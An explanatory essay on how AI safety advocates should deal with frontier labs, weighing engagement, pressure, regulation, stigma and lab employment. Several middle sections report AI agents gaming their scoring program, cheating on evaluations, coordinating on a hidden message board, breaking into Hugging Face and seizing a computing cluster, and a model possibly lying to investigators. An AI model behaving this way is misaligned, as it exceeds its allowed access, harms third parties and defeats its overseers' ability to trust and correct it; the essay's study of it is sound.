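# How AI safety advocates should treat frontier labs: engagement, public pressure, regulation or stigma

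## What choices do safety advocates have in dealing with frontier labs?

A frontier lab is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, that trains the most capable general AI models. A safety advocate is a person or group, inside or outside such a company, working to reduce catastrophic risk from advanced AI. The field uses "catastrophic" in a strong sense, and Burden (2023), in *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, describes the aim as preventing AI from posing risks morally comparable to human extinction or worse.

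Advocates who share that fear disagree about how to treat the companies. They can cooperate with a lab to change it (engagement), impose consequences for its conduct (public pressure), bind it by law (regulation), or make the work itself disreputable (stigma). Different groups have pursued these options at the same time for years. In May 2023 protesters picketed DeepMind's London headquarters, and at about the same time researchers from DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic were working with several non-profits on safety protocols, according to Fortune's *Top A.I. companies are getting serious about A.I. safety* (2023).

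### A shared past

People were worried about AI risk before the frontier labs existed. In *AI risk was not invented by AI CEOs to hype their companies*, a co-founder of the research group AI Impacts remembers about twenty worried people living in the South Bay, near San Francisco, in 2009. DeepMind was founded a year later. One of its founders, Shane Legg, had written his doctoral thesis on superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability), according to a 2022 post on the blog Astral Codex Ten. Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in DeepMind, fears that the race to build such systems could end in extinction, Salon reported in 2024.

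OpenAI (2015) introduced itself as a non-profit with no need to earn a financial return. Its founders wrote that it was hard to imagine how much human-level AI "could damage society if built or used incorrectly". In 2021 Dario Amodei and six other former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, which presented itself as the more safety-conscious alternative.

Some founders of frontier labs feared the technology they set out to build. The Astral Codex Ten post guesses that DeepMind's founders hoped to avoid a race by gathering the talent under cautious leadership. Anthropic gave its own reasons in *Core views on AI safety* (2023). It argued that the most serious problems may appear only in systems near human level, that some safety methods work only on large models, and that getting convincing evidence of danger will require large models. It also conceded that research with a safety motive could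 speed up the arrival of dangerous technology.

Astral Codex Ten compared the resulting social arrangement to a world in which oil companies and environmental groups counted as two wings of one "fossil fuel community" and went to the same parties. In 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence extinction warning from the non-profit Center for AI Safety, as The New York Times' *AI Poses Risk of Extinction, Industry Leaders Warn* reported. The Center's director, Dan Hendrycks, then became an adviser to Elon Musk's lab xAI (now SpaceXAI). VentureBeat's *Doomer advisor joins Musk's xAI* described the move as a sign that such ideas were going mainstream. In November 2026 the Center joined a campaign against Anthropic's safety claims just before the company's stock market debut.

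Many safety advocates work at the labs. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to deliberately pace automated AI development. The signatories include Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

Not every lab has this background. The non-profit Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Extreme Risk Transparency & Engagement* (2025), a record of what company leaders have said about extreme risk, quotes Meta's president of global affairs dismissing the subject as a "moral panic", though Meta AI's chief scientist signed the July statement.

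### Some basic concepts

Capabilities work is research and engineering that aims to make AI systems more powerful, while safety work aims to make them less likely to cause harm, but the two overlap. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, makes a chatbot better behaved and also easier to sell. Anthropic thinks developing this technique was safety research, but noted in 2023 that the safety community often argues about whether it "really" was.

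A voluntary commitment is a safety promise that a company makes publicly and no law enforces. The most elaborate kind is the safety framework, a lab's published policy on which dangers it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Holden Karnofsky, who developed the idea in 2023 with the model-testing organisation METR, explains the original logic in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. A company declares in advance that training a model with certain abilities is unsafe until certain protections are in place, which gives it a reason to develop those protections quickly. Anthropic published the first such policy, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The company can rewrite the policy, and Anthropic (2026) lists eight versions up to May 2026. Outsiders also depend on the company for much of what they know about compliance. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the AI governance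 research centre GovAI, welcomed the risk reports that came with the third version but noted that they still rely largely on self-reporting.

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) means AI systems building more capable AI systems. Some labs count any contribution by AI to the next model, while others count only a fully autonomous loop, as ABC News' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026) explains. In the loose sense, RSI has gone on for years, because engineers write training code with help from the previous model. People fear the autonomous loop because AI works much faster than human researchers, so each generation could arrive before anyone had understood the last. In September 2026 Anthropic said that its model Claude was leading 26% of the company's model research and development, under human supervision. OpenAI's target for an automated AI researcher is March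 2028.

### Four options and one unfinished safety test

Each option pulls a different lever, and each has to move a different person.

| Option | What advocates do | Lever | Who must move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement | Advise a lab, do joint research with it, test its models, take a job there | Information and trust | A manager |
| Public pressure | Raise the reputational, commercial or political cost of a lab's conduct | Reputation and revenue | A customer |
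| Regulation | Seek laws that bind the labs, with penalties | Legal duty | A legislator |
| Stigma | Spread moral disapproval of capabilities work | Talent and status | A recruit |

Suppose a lab plans to release a model on Friday. Its safety framework calls for testing whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon or carry out a cyberattack, but the testers have finished only the biological weapon tests. A rival released a strong model last week.

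Advocates who choose engagement talk privately to the manager who approves the release, and the manager is free to ignore them. An employee or outside tester who has seen the results can explain which missing test matters most, how many days it needs, and which temporary safeguard might cover the gap. What advocates can contribute depends on their access. In September 2026, Amodei proposed giving independent evaluators offices, badges and company laptops, and committed Anthropic to doing so. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company would follow, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026).

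Public pressure works only if someone outside the lab learns that the tests are unfinished. Campaigners can then show journalists, investors and the companies that buy access to the model what the lab promised and which results are missing. They want Friday's release to harm the lab more than a delay would. Protests are the most visible form of pressure, but they are often small. AFP's *'We don’t want to die'* (2026) reports that about a hundred people stood outside Anthropic's San Francisco offices on the day the company went public. A crowd that size doesn't reduce anyone's revenue, so its effect depends on who hears about it afterwards.

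Regulation would probably come too late for Friday, unless a suitable law already exists. A legislature could require every lab to complete such tests before release and let a regulator block a model that lacks them. Last week's rival would then face the same rule, which is the main appeal of this option. Existing general laws can also apply to labs. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI under its unfair competition and public nuisance laws. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous, and that in July hundreds of its AI agents got out and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, over roughly two and a half days. AP's *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) reported that the state also accuses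 the company of deceptive safety claims. If a court agrees, OpenAI will face legal consequences for making false safety promises, even though no law required it to make them.

Stigma influences the engineer who decides next year whether to help build the following model, so it won't change what happens on Friday either. If her friends and former professors think less of that job, some people like her will work elsewhere, and the lab will have to pay more to hire the rest. In 2022, Astral Codex Ten described a mild version, in which people would glare a little at a friend who goes into capabilities research instead of offering the customary congratulations.

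### Conduct, existence and employees

Criticising a lab's conduct, opposing its existence and condemning its employees are different things, but people at the lab often mistake one for another.

Some critics object to a lab's conduct, such as releasing a model with half its tests missing. The lab can meet that objection by finishing the tests. Others think no company should be building such systems. Better tests will not satisfy them, so the lab has little reason to bargain with them. Senator Bernie Sanders's push to force a pause and make the most advanced AI illegal is opposition of this second kind, although it targets an activity and not any one company. Some positions fall in between. The 2023 protesters, for example, wanted work on human-level AI to stop only until scientists had learned how to make it safe, though that could take a long time.

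Condemning employees means judging individuals, and careless condemnation covers the person running the missing tests as well as the person who wants to skip them. Stigma comes closest to this, because disapproval of an activity tends to spread to the people who do it. But advocates can think a job is harmful without thinking the person who holds it is wicked, and there is a practical reason to keep those judgements separate. Some of the people best placed to delay Friday's release work at the lab, and 1,386 people in such jobs have already signed a public request for the means to slow down.

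### The beliefs behind the disagreement

Most quarrels over tactics come from four questions on which well-informed people differ.

Advocates' choice of strategy depends partly on how likely they think catastrophe is. When AI Impacts surveyed AI experts in 2016, the median respondent gave a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome such as human extinction. *What mattered · week 47* (2026), from the newsletter Way Into AI, reports that Paul Christiano, who invented reinforcement learning from human feedback, said in November 2026 that the chance of AI seizing control in the next twelve months was nearer to 10% than to 1%. These estimates concern different questions, and nobody can check either against a track record. Anthropic laid out three scenarios in 2023. If safety turns out to be easy, what any single lab does matters less. If it is hard but solvable, careful research at the frontier could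 decide the outcome. If it is essentially unsolvable, nobody should build very advanced AI, and Anthropic's job would be to prove the danger and sound the alarm. An advocate who thinks the unsolvable case is likely would see little value in getting a lab to test its next release more thoroughly.

**Is a lab that stops simply replaced?** Shaming works best on companies that care about their reputation, so it may slow them while others continue. Astral Codex Ten asked whether readers would prefer superintelligence from OpenAI in 2040, Facebook in 2044 or China in 2048, using made-up dates. Anthropic argued similarly in the third version of its safety framework that if one developer paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. The argument is serious, but it is also convenient for a company that wants to continue. Its strength depends on how far behind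 the next lab is and how much less careful it is. Astral Codex Ten acknowledged that a delay of thirty years, rather than four, might change the answer. People who find the replacement worry convincing tend to want rules that cover all labs at once, preferably including Chinese ones.

**Are the leaders sincere?** On 12 September 2026, Amodei, Musk, Altman and DeepMind's Demis Hassabis all endorsed slower or more carefully paced development within a nine-hour period (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). Advocates who believe them have good reason to help work out the details. David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that failing to do so would expose "just another bid for regulatory capture", an attempt to have rules written in the companies' own favour. Sincerity may also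 matter less than it seems, because even a sincere chief executive has investors and competitors. That is why critics expect Anthropic's stock market listing to test its priorities (McQue, 2026, *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?*).

The best choice depends partly on how much time is left. Amodei wrote in September that rogue AI agents could take over the internet in as little as six months. The *AI 2027* forecasters now think a superhuman AI researcher will most likely arrive in 2027, according to Way Into AI. On that schedule, stigma would come too late to matter much because it works through career choices, and so would any law that takes years to pass. Both look far better if there are two decades left. Short timelines make people who already have access to the labs more valuable, but they also leave less time to find out whether trusting a lab was a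 mistake, so they do not clearly favour engagement.

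## What can advocates gain by cooperating with the labs, and what does it cost them?

Research groups and charities can cooperate with a lab without any of their staff joining it. They offer their labour, silence or good name, and hope for information or influence in return.

Outside testing before a release usually starts with a contract that sets out what the evaluator will examine, which versions of the model it will see and what it must keep secret. The evaluator runs its tests, questions the lab's staff and drafts a report. The lab checks the draft for confidential material, the evaluator publishes it, and the lab alone decides whether to release the model. OpenAI gave outside teams early versions of GPT-5 before releasing it in 2025, according to the company's *Strengthening safety with external testing*. The teams tested the model's hacking ability, its help with planning laboratory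 work and its willingness to deceive its overseers. Evaluators provide skilled work and promise secrecy, and in return they learn things that no other outsider can.

Joint research can give outsiders more access to a lab. METR, the model-testing organisation, reported in March 2026 that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and had found several new vulnerabilities. The work tested Anthropic's security and taught METR how a real monitoring system fails. A lighter option is to review a lab's own safety argument, as the non-profit Redwood Research did for an OpenAI post about accidentally grading its models' written reasoning during training. *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis and invited other labs to ask for similar reviews.

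Advising a lab privately demands less of advocates, but outsiders can rarely tell whether it worked. The adviser keeps what she learns confidential, and in exchange the lab listens to her. Advocates who help draft a lab's safety framework give the lab their expertise and some legitimacy in return for a written threshold they can later hold it to. Paul Christiano encouraged advocates to support such frameworks in 2023, but wrote at the time that the frameworks were no substitute for regulation.

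Shared standards can spread a good practice to several companies at once. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set up the Frontier Model Forum for this purpose in 2023, with an initial $10 million for safety research. Advocates who work through such a body can move only as fast as all its members will accept. Sharing also carries some risk, because a company may alert rivals to a profitable ability when it shares a good test for a dangerous one.

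### Scott Alexander's case for staying friendly

Scott Alexander set out the case for cooperation in a 2022 essay on Astral Codex Ten. He thought the argument for turning against the labs was "pretty slim". He used his "fossil fuel community" comparison to express the opposing view, that people who think AI could end the world ought to be hostile to the companies building it.

Alexander's first reason against shaming the labs was that it would slow DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, where people took safety advocates seriously, and hand the lead to companies such as Facebook. Events have since weakened this argument in two ways. The Next Web reported that in February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge never to train a model without adequate safety measures already in place, and committed only to matching its competitors' safety efforts. If a careful lab is only as careful as its rivals, the world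 loses less when a rival overtakes it. Facebook's parent company, Meta, also gave METR access to its most capable internal AI in early 2026, as did the three labs Alexander considered friendly. Meta may still be much less careful than those labs, but safety advocates can now talk to it.

Alexander also thought advocates had a lot to lose. The labs funded safety teams that did good work and gave those teams the latest models, and openly breaking with the labs might end that. This part of his case has held up best, since some outsiders now have far more access than they did in 2022. But that access also makes them more reluctant to offend a lab.

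Alexander's worry about recruits is harder to judge. AI researchers were then neutral or mildly positive about safety, and he feared they would come to see its advocates the way Texas oilmen see environmentalists. Despite years of protests outside the labs, many researchers still share safety advocates' concerns. On 28 July 2026, *Pacing the Frontier* had 1,134 signatories, including 533 who worked at Anthropic and 330 at OpenAI. This is weak evidence against his fear, because many advocates kept cooperating with the labs throughout, and nobody has seen how researchers would react if advocates generally stopped. Many of the Anthropic signatories also probably cared about safety before they joined the company.

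Finally, he hoped that friendly labs would agree to stopgap measures, and perhaps slow down when it mattered. Demis Hassabis sometimes said that DeepMind might do so near superintelligence. In August 2026 OpenAI did slow down for a while. It paused reinforcement learning (training by reward) for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy, and kept its largest planned run of this kind on hold. It also expanded its monitoring, which took roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes these steps mainly to the Hugging Face attack and to early evidence that its upcoming model Astra might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in the company's safety framework.

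OpenAI did not credit outside evaluators with the decision. Advocates can claim some indirect influence because they had spent years urging labs to write down such thresholds, but the more obvious cause was that OpenAI's own agents had broken into another company. Alexander was right that a friendly lab might slow down, but this episode doesn't show that friendliness was the reason.

### Did safety advocates speed AI up?

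Alexander argued against treating the labs as enemies, and one reason he gave was that they began among people worried about AI. Critics of the safety movement think the same history shows how much damage cooperation has already done.

Their case begins with reinforcement learning from human feedback. Christiano published the technique in 2017 with colleagues including Dario Amodei, who was then at OpenAI. Amodei wanted to move it beyond toy problems, and told the journalist Karen Hao in 2019 that his team needed "a language model that humans can give feedback on". He went on to co-lead the team that built GPT-2 and GPT-3, OpenAI's early large language models. In January 2020 he and several colleagues published a paper on scaling laws, which describe how models improve predictably with more data, computing power and size. Most of Anthropic's seven founders co-wrote the paper, and other labs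 could use it as a guide to improving their own models.

The researchers and their supporters gave three justifications for scaling, and critics have an answer to each.

- **Someone else would have done it soon.** Google had invented the transformer, the design underlying these models, but its executives did not make large language models an urgent priority until OpenAI released ChatGPT.
- **A careful team that got ahead could use its lead to make the models safe.** OpenAI's papers and demonstrations helped competitors to catch up, and GPT-3 became a commercial product sooner than Amodei wanted.
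- **Steady progress now avoids a sudden jump later, when unused computer chips have piled up.** A company with no interest in safety could say exactly the same thing.

The critics estimate that these researchers brought a product like ChatGPT forward by at least a few years. Nobody can check that estimate, because it depends on what Google, Meta and others would have done without GPT-3, and Google had already invented the transformer and had the money to develop it. The scaling work probably did bring the date forward by some amount, since the people who did it were unusually good at it and published what they found.

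The charge extends to investors. Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in DeepMind and Anthropic, accepts that it is fair to ask why someone who fears AI invests in it. He replies that Anthropic's founders would have easily raised the money elsewhere, and that he spends the proceeds on AI safety. He also says it isn't obvious to him that the world would be better if he had declined. His claim about fundraising is plausible, since the founders had just built GPT-3. It is a weaker answer to the complaint that respected safety donors also gave Anthropic their approval, which may have helped it recruit.

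This history counts most heavily against doing capabilities work, funding it, or developing safety methods that make a product easier to sell, and much less against outside testing. An evaluator who tests a nearly finished model for hacking ability does little to speed up the lab and may delay it by a few days. Even advocates who accept all of this criticism could test models in good conscience. It is harder to say whether they should take jobs at the labs.

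### What evaluators got in 2026

Three exercises in 2026 show what outsiders can now obtain, and on what terms.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes the most ambitious example, a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR wanted to know whether AI agents working inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal AI, including the raw chain of thought, the text a model writes as it works through a problem. The companies also answered questions about how they used and monitored their agents. METR wrote a private report for each company, agreed with it which secrets could be made public, and then published an assessment of the whole industry. It concluded that agents at the time could plausibly have started small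 rogue deployments but could not have made them very hard to shut down.

Outsiders could hardly have reached that conclusion without this access. METR says in its *June 2026 progress report* (2026) that the deeper access let it put a limit on the risk without the caveats its earlier projects had needed. The terms were also better than in some earlier arrangements, because the companies had no approval rights over the industry report.

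In June, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release. OpenAI supplied the final model, a version with its restrictions removed, and the raw chain of thought. METR tried to measure Sol's "time horizon", the length of task that the model completes half the time, where length is how long the task takes a skilled person. Sol cheated so often that the result depended almost entirely on how METR scored the cheating.

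| How METR treated cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |
| Discarded those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |

METR didn't trust any of these figures, so it relied on other test scores from OpenAI and the general trend in AI. It judged that Sol could not fully automate AI research and did not meet OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for self-improvement. A finding like that gives a company no reason to delay a release, and METR did not report that its work had changed anything about this one.

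METR was also somewhat reassured that OpenAI had caught Sol cheating and was willing to report it, reasoning that the company would probably catch worse behaviour too. METR published this on 26 June. On the same day, agents inside OpenAI gained administrator access to an internal service for downloading software, according to the timeline in OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). In late May, one of the company's teams had seen agents leaving each other messages through that service, but the leaders who handled a security incident there in early July did not know how significant that observation was.

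METR's judgement of Sol may still have been sound, because a different, unreleased model drove most of the attack that followed. METR seems to have had less reason to be comfortable with OpenAI's ability to catch dangerous behaviour, since OpenAI admitted in August that its monitoring had not covered every run in which models used tools. METR had warned in June that a test before release could not establish whether a lab's monitoring worked, which would require deep access to internal systems. It therefore knew about this limit but could do little about it under the terms it had.

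After the attack, OpenAI brought in outsiders to study what its agents had done. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe six days of work at OpenAI's offices in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra are METR staff, and Greenblatt, of Redwood, was on contract to METR. They read about 1,300 transcripts with the help of AI and found that roughly 1,200 agents had sent each other over 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of the agents joined the attack.

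The outsiders also worked out why the agents attacked Hugging Face. Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to complete honestly, so they looked for a general way to fool the program that scored them. They attacked mainly to learn how that program worked. OpenAI published its own account the same day. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), it was 37 pages long, while the outsiders' account was 91.

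| | Four-company pilot | GPT-5.6 Sol test | Hugging Face inquiry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who set the scope | METR, working with the companies | METR chose its tests; OpenAI chose what to share | OpenAI set the dates; both sides agreed on seven questions |
| What evaluators saw | Internal models, raw reasoning, answers about monitoring | Final and unrestricted versions, raw reasoning | About 1,300 transcripts and the message board, but not the main model |
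| Control over publication | Companies could withhold their secrets or quit silently | OpenAI had to approve the post | OpenAI could redact anything not yet public |
| Effect on a release | None intended | METR reported none | None intended |

METR designed only the Sol test around a release. The other two exercises produced public knowledge that regulators, journalists and rival labs can use. That is a real gain, but many people who hear that outsiders have checked a model imagine a test designed around its release.

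### The price of access

OpenAI described the August inquiry as independent. Commenters on the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* objected strongly to that word. One argued that no other industry would call such a report independent, because OpenAI could redact it and decline to invite the authors back. Another asked why the inquiry skipped the days after 13 July, when agents took over one of OpenAI's own computing clusters.

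The inquiry had substantial limits. Its seven questions covered what the agents did, how they reasoned and whether they hid it, but not how the behaviour arose in training, whether it belonged to a wider pattern, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. METR had listed all three as things such an investigation could cover in a post shortly before the inquiry. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reported its call. OpenAI had also blocked access to the main model, so nobody could run new experiments on it. OpenAI told the investigators that its own researchers had no access either.

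In September 2026 one critic described two habits behind arrangements like this: scope control, where a lab decides what outsiders may examine, and frame control, where it decides how people hear about the results. The critic thought safety advocates had become far too lenient about both, partly because they know and like people at the labs, and proposed that evaluators refuse any engagement in which the lab sets the scope unless that is publicly disclosed. The rule would still allow the inquiry by Wijk and colleagues, who listed their seven questions, the dates and many of the topics they had to leave alone.

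Labs have a reasonable case for some control over what outside evaluators see and publish. A raw chain of thought can reveal how a company trains its models, and METR agrees that developers should be able to check reports for trade secrets. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI employee, doubts that this justifies such tight limits. In the AI Now Institute's *After OpenAI’s Bots Went Rogue, Watchdogs Were Kept on a Short Leash*, she points out that outsiders get access to nuclear and aircraft systems, whose makers also care about intellectual property. Her comparison shows that inspection and secrecy can coexist. But inspectors in those industries get much of their power from the law, and evaluators who depend on a lab's invitation don't have that power.

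METR takes no payment from labs for these assessments, but it accepts free model access and credits from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. The August inquiry used about $400,000 worth of credits. The investigators had too little time to read transcripts that often ran to millions of tokens (word fragments), so they had GPT-5.6 Sol do much of the reading, although some Sol agents had joined the attack. They found that Sol often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reviewing, and they could not rule out that it had lied to them. More days on site, or another company's model, might have given the investigators more independence than refusing the free credits would have.

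Dependence on the labs' goodwill is the larger problem. Wijk and colleagues at METR wrote that they knew a harsh report might discourage labs from inviting outsiders after future incidents, and that this affected their judgement calls during drafting and redaction. In the four-company pilot, METR set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions and tried not to invite comparisons between companies. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant". Most careful writers would cut such a claim anyway. The lack of comparisons is a greater loss to the public, because customers and legislators want to know which lab is worst.

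Because the silent exit clause let any company leave the pilot without explanation, readers also can't tell whether a fifth company started and then dropped out. One reader of METR's summary described the imbalance well: "The evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation."

METR replies that it stands by its conclusions and that OpenAI's review of the Sol post did not change them. It adds that informal arrangements let evaluators and labs try out methods before anyone fixes them in formal rules. The published reports give METR some support. It reported that Sol had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model it had tested with the same set-up, and the August report contains little that OpenAI would have chosen to publicise. The evaluators do not seem to have hidden the main findings, and readers have more reason to worry about questions that nobody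 investigated.

Advocates should also worry that cooperating with a lab lends it credibility. METR warned that its Sol test "shouldn't be interpreted as robust formal oversight", but many more people will hear that independent experts examined the model than will read that warning. An evaluator can limit the damage by putting the terms of the test at the top of its report, as METR did for Sol, and by correcting a lab that overstates them.

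Some commenters thought the August investigators should have publicly withdrawn because they could not examine how the agents' coordination began. One argued that they had leverage, since OpenAI had already announced the outside assessment and a walkout would have embarrassed it. But a walkout would probably also have left the public with only OpenAI's account. The investigators stayed, and in their drafts they noted gaps in the data. OpenAI, which had planned for two days on site, invited them back twice and supplied a much fuller set of transcripts, while the seven questions stayed the same.

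## Should people who fear AI work at a frontier lab?

An outside evaluator works with a lab for a few weeks and sees only what her contract allows. An employee can use the lab's strongest models every day, argue with the people who make decisions, and learn about a problem long before the public does. But the lab also sets her tasks, and some of them may speed up the technology she fears.

### The case for joining

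Joe Carlsmith's *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025) gives one of the fullest arguments for taking such a job. Carlsmith, a philosopher, had spent almost seven years studying AI risk at Open Philanthropy, a large charitable funder. He was moving to Anthropic to help design the character and values of its model, Claude, and to see how a lab works after years of writing about labs from a distance. He still put the chance of AI destroying humanity's future in double digits and thought nobody had an adequate plan for building superintelligence. In his view, the only viable justification for trying to build it was that somebody else might do so anyway.

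The careers charity 80,000 Hours sets out the general case for working at a lab in *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023, last substantially updated in August 2024). A safety researcher at a lab gets stronger models, more computing power and better-informed colleagues. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports that some researchers elsewhere feel their work matters less without access to the models. Security staff can stop thieves from copying a model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work, which probably helps even if the company is careless in other ways. Policy staff can write the safety framework and get to know the people who must follow it.

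An employee can also raise the alarm by complaining internally, blowing the whistle or resigning. 80,000 Hours thinks this often makes no difference, and tells readers not to take a job mainly to change a company's culture. Its overall recommendation is "it's complicated". Most jobs at a lab, including scaling, product and marketing, mainly help the company build more powerful systems sooner, and 80,000 Hours advises against them unless the applicant trusts the company's leadership a great deal. 80,000 Hours discloses that a co-founder of its largest funder is married to Anthropic's president, so it isn't neutral, but its advice is still much more guarded than a recruiter's would be.

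Carlsmith lists things that a frontier lab is unusually well placed to do, such as sharing evidence of danger and supporting good regulation. But he is wary of any plan that relies on Anthropic doing them even if that would cripple its business. This weakens the case for joining, because an employee probably has least influence over the most expensive decisions, such as whether to stop training a dangerous model.

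### Remmelt Ellen's four reasons against

Remmelt Ellen wants society to restrict the labs and thinks safety researchers should stay out of them. Ellen (2024), in *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research at AGI labs*, gave four reasons. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI with roughly human-level ability across the board.)

He calls the first "interactive complexity". Engineers keep making models more complex and connecting them to more of the outside world, and he thinks safety researchers can't invent general containment methods fast enough to catch up. If he is right, safety research at a university is hopeless too, and worried people should work on stopping AI development. Carlsmith agrees that restraint is extremely important but wants safety research as well, because a pause mostly buys time for that research and a permanent one may not hold. Ellen's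 pessimism has some support inside the labs. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science (research on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) at Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, though that doesn't mean no plan is possible.

Safety work can also make AI more capable or easier to sell, as reinforcement learning from human feedback did. Ellen adds that a researcher who studies dangerous abilities may give her colleagues ideas for building them. 80,000 Hours accepts that some alignment research speeds the field up, but guesses that a lot of it still reduces risk overall. An applicant can avoid much of this problem by choosing a job such as protecting model weights, which does little to improve the model.

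Ellen's point about competitive pressure has held up best. He wrote that DeepMind had merged with Google Brain to do research it could commercialise, that OpenAI had partnered with Microsoft, and that Anthropic had pitched investors a model ten times more capable. Managers under such pressure can move a safety researcher to product work, who must then comply or lose her job. 80,000 Hours tells employees to watch for changes in their role, keep some savings and be ready to quit. This is good advice, but it mostly protects the employee, because the company is still under the same pressure if she leaves.

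Finally, Ellen argues that respected safety researchers make a lab look responsible, which helps it recruit idealistic engineers, lobby politicians and win customers. One reader replied that the lab would hire somebody else and look almost as responsible. Carlsmith tried to limit the damage by publishing his doubts about Anthropic before he started, though few of Claude's users will read them. Ellen made a similar complaint about 80,000 Hours, whose job board advertised lab jobs to people who might never see the charity's warnings. The charity removed one listing he had flagged. A staff member defended the rest, saying that even a lab job outside safety could be the best step for some readers.

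### A calculation with a replacement

The reader who answered Ellen was relying on a common argument. The lab will fill the post anyway, so an applicant should compare herself with the next candidate:

Net effect = (her safety contribution − the next candidate's) − (her acceleration − the next candidate's)

Acceleration here means how much a person speeds up dangerous AI. Suppose one unit of acceleration does as much harm as one unit of safety work does good. All the numbers below are invented.

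| Situation | Applicant: safety, acceleration | Next candidate: safety, acceleration | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety post; the next candidate is less worried about catastrophe | 10, 6 | 6, 5 | +3 |
| Safety post; the next candidate is just as good at safety work | 10, 6 | 10, 5 | −1 |
| Safety post; the lab would leave it empty | 10, 6 | 0, 0 | +4 |
| Capabilities post; the next candidate is indifferent to safety | 2, 10 | 0, 9 | +1 |
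| Capabilities post; the lab would leave it empty | 2, 10 | 0, 0 | −8 |

Whether to take the safety post depends mainly on how good the next candidate is. Taking it does net harm if that person's safety contribution is above 9, which is quite possible at a lab that many safety advocates want to join.

The expected effect of taking the capabilities post depends on whether the lab would otherwise have found someone else. If the chance that it would is p, the expected effect is 9p − 8, which is positive only when p is above about 89%. 80,000 Hours doubts that people are so easy to replace. An applicant who gets an offer is probably better than the next person in line, and labs that pay high salaries and hire fast are probably short of talent. One of its anonymous advisers was less concerned, noting that about 6,000 authors attended the machine learning conference NeurIPS in 2021, so one more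 researcher would hardly matter. But far fewer people know how to train a frontier model, so one more of them could matter a good deal.

Ellen's first reason amounts to setting every safety figure to zero, which changes the first row from +3 to −1. The first row also becomes negative if acceleration is more than four times as harmful as the table assumes. Most disagreements about lab jobs are about these inputs, which nobody has measured.

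The formula also leaves out what the applicant would do if she turned the job down. If she could achieve 5 units at METR or the British government's AI Security Institute, taking a lab job worth 3 would be a mistake. Carlsmith thought finding better work elsewhere was the most likely reason he would leave Anthropic.

### Pay, colleagues and changing one's mind

An applicant may also overestimate how much she will contribute to safety, because the job can change what she believes. Labs pay very well, and much of the pay comes as shares that employees receive only if they stay. 80,000 Hours warns that these "golden handcuffs" keep some people in their jobs after they think they should have left.

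Carlsmith took the shares. A reader objected that someone who evaluates Claude shouldn't stand to lose a fortune if he concludes that further training is unsafe. Carlsmith agreed that this was a real conflict of interest but kept the shares for the time being, partly because he could donate the money and partly for ordinary reasons such as family and security. He said he might give up the shares later.

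Another Anthropic employee replied that the shares barely affected their decisions, and that friends, status and a reluctance to upset people influenced them much more. If that is typical, giving up the shares would remove only a small part of the bias. The employee also said that Anthropic matches share donations from relatively early staff three to one, on up to half of their holding. Charities could gain a great deal from this, but it also gives them a reason to want Anthropic's share price to rise.

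*A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (Zarkesh, 2026) describes the social influence from experience. In it, Zarkesh explains why he quit Anthropic about three months earlier, after almost two years there, by which time he was leading a research infrastructure team. He still thinks the company selects for altruistic people and that Dario Amodei cares deeply about the world, but he worries that altruism makes compromise easier. If staff believe that Anthropic will do more good than its rivals, keeping it ahead looks like a moral duty. He says the company was at first unsure whether to do capabilities work at all, then planned to stay near the frontier without accelerating it, and later came to think that pushing it forward was desirable. His doubts grew stronger after he left and had hundreds of conversations with people elsewhere.

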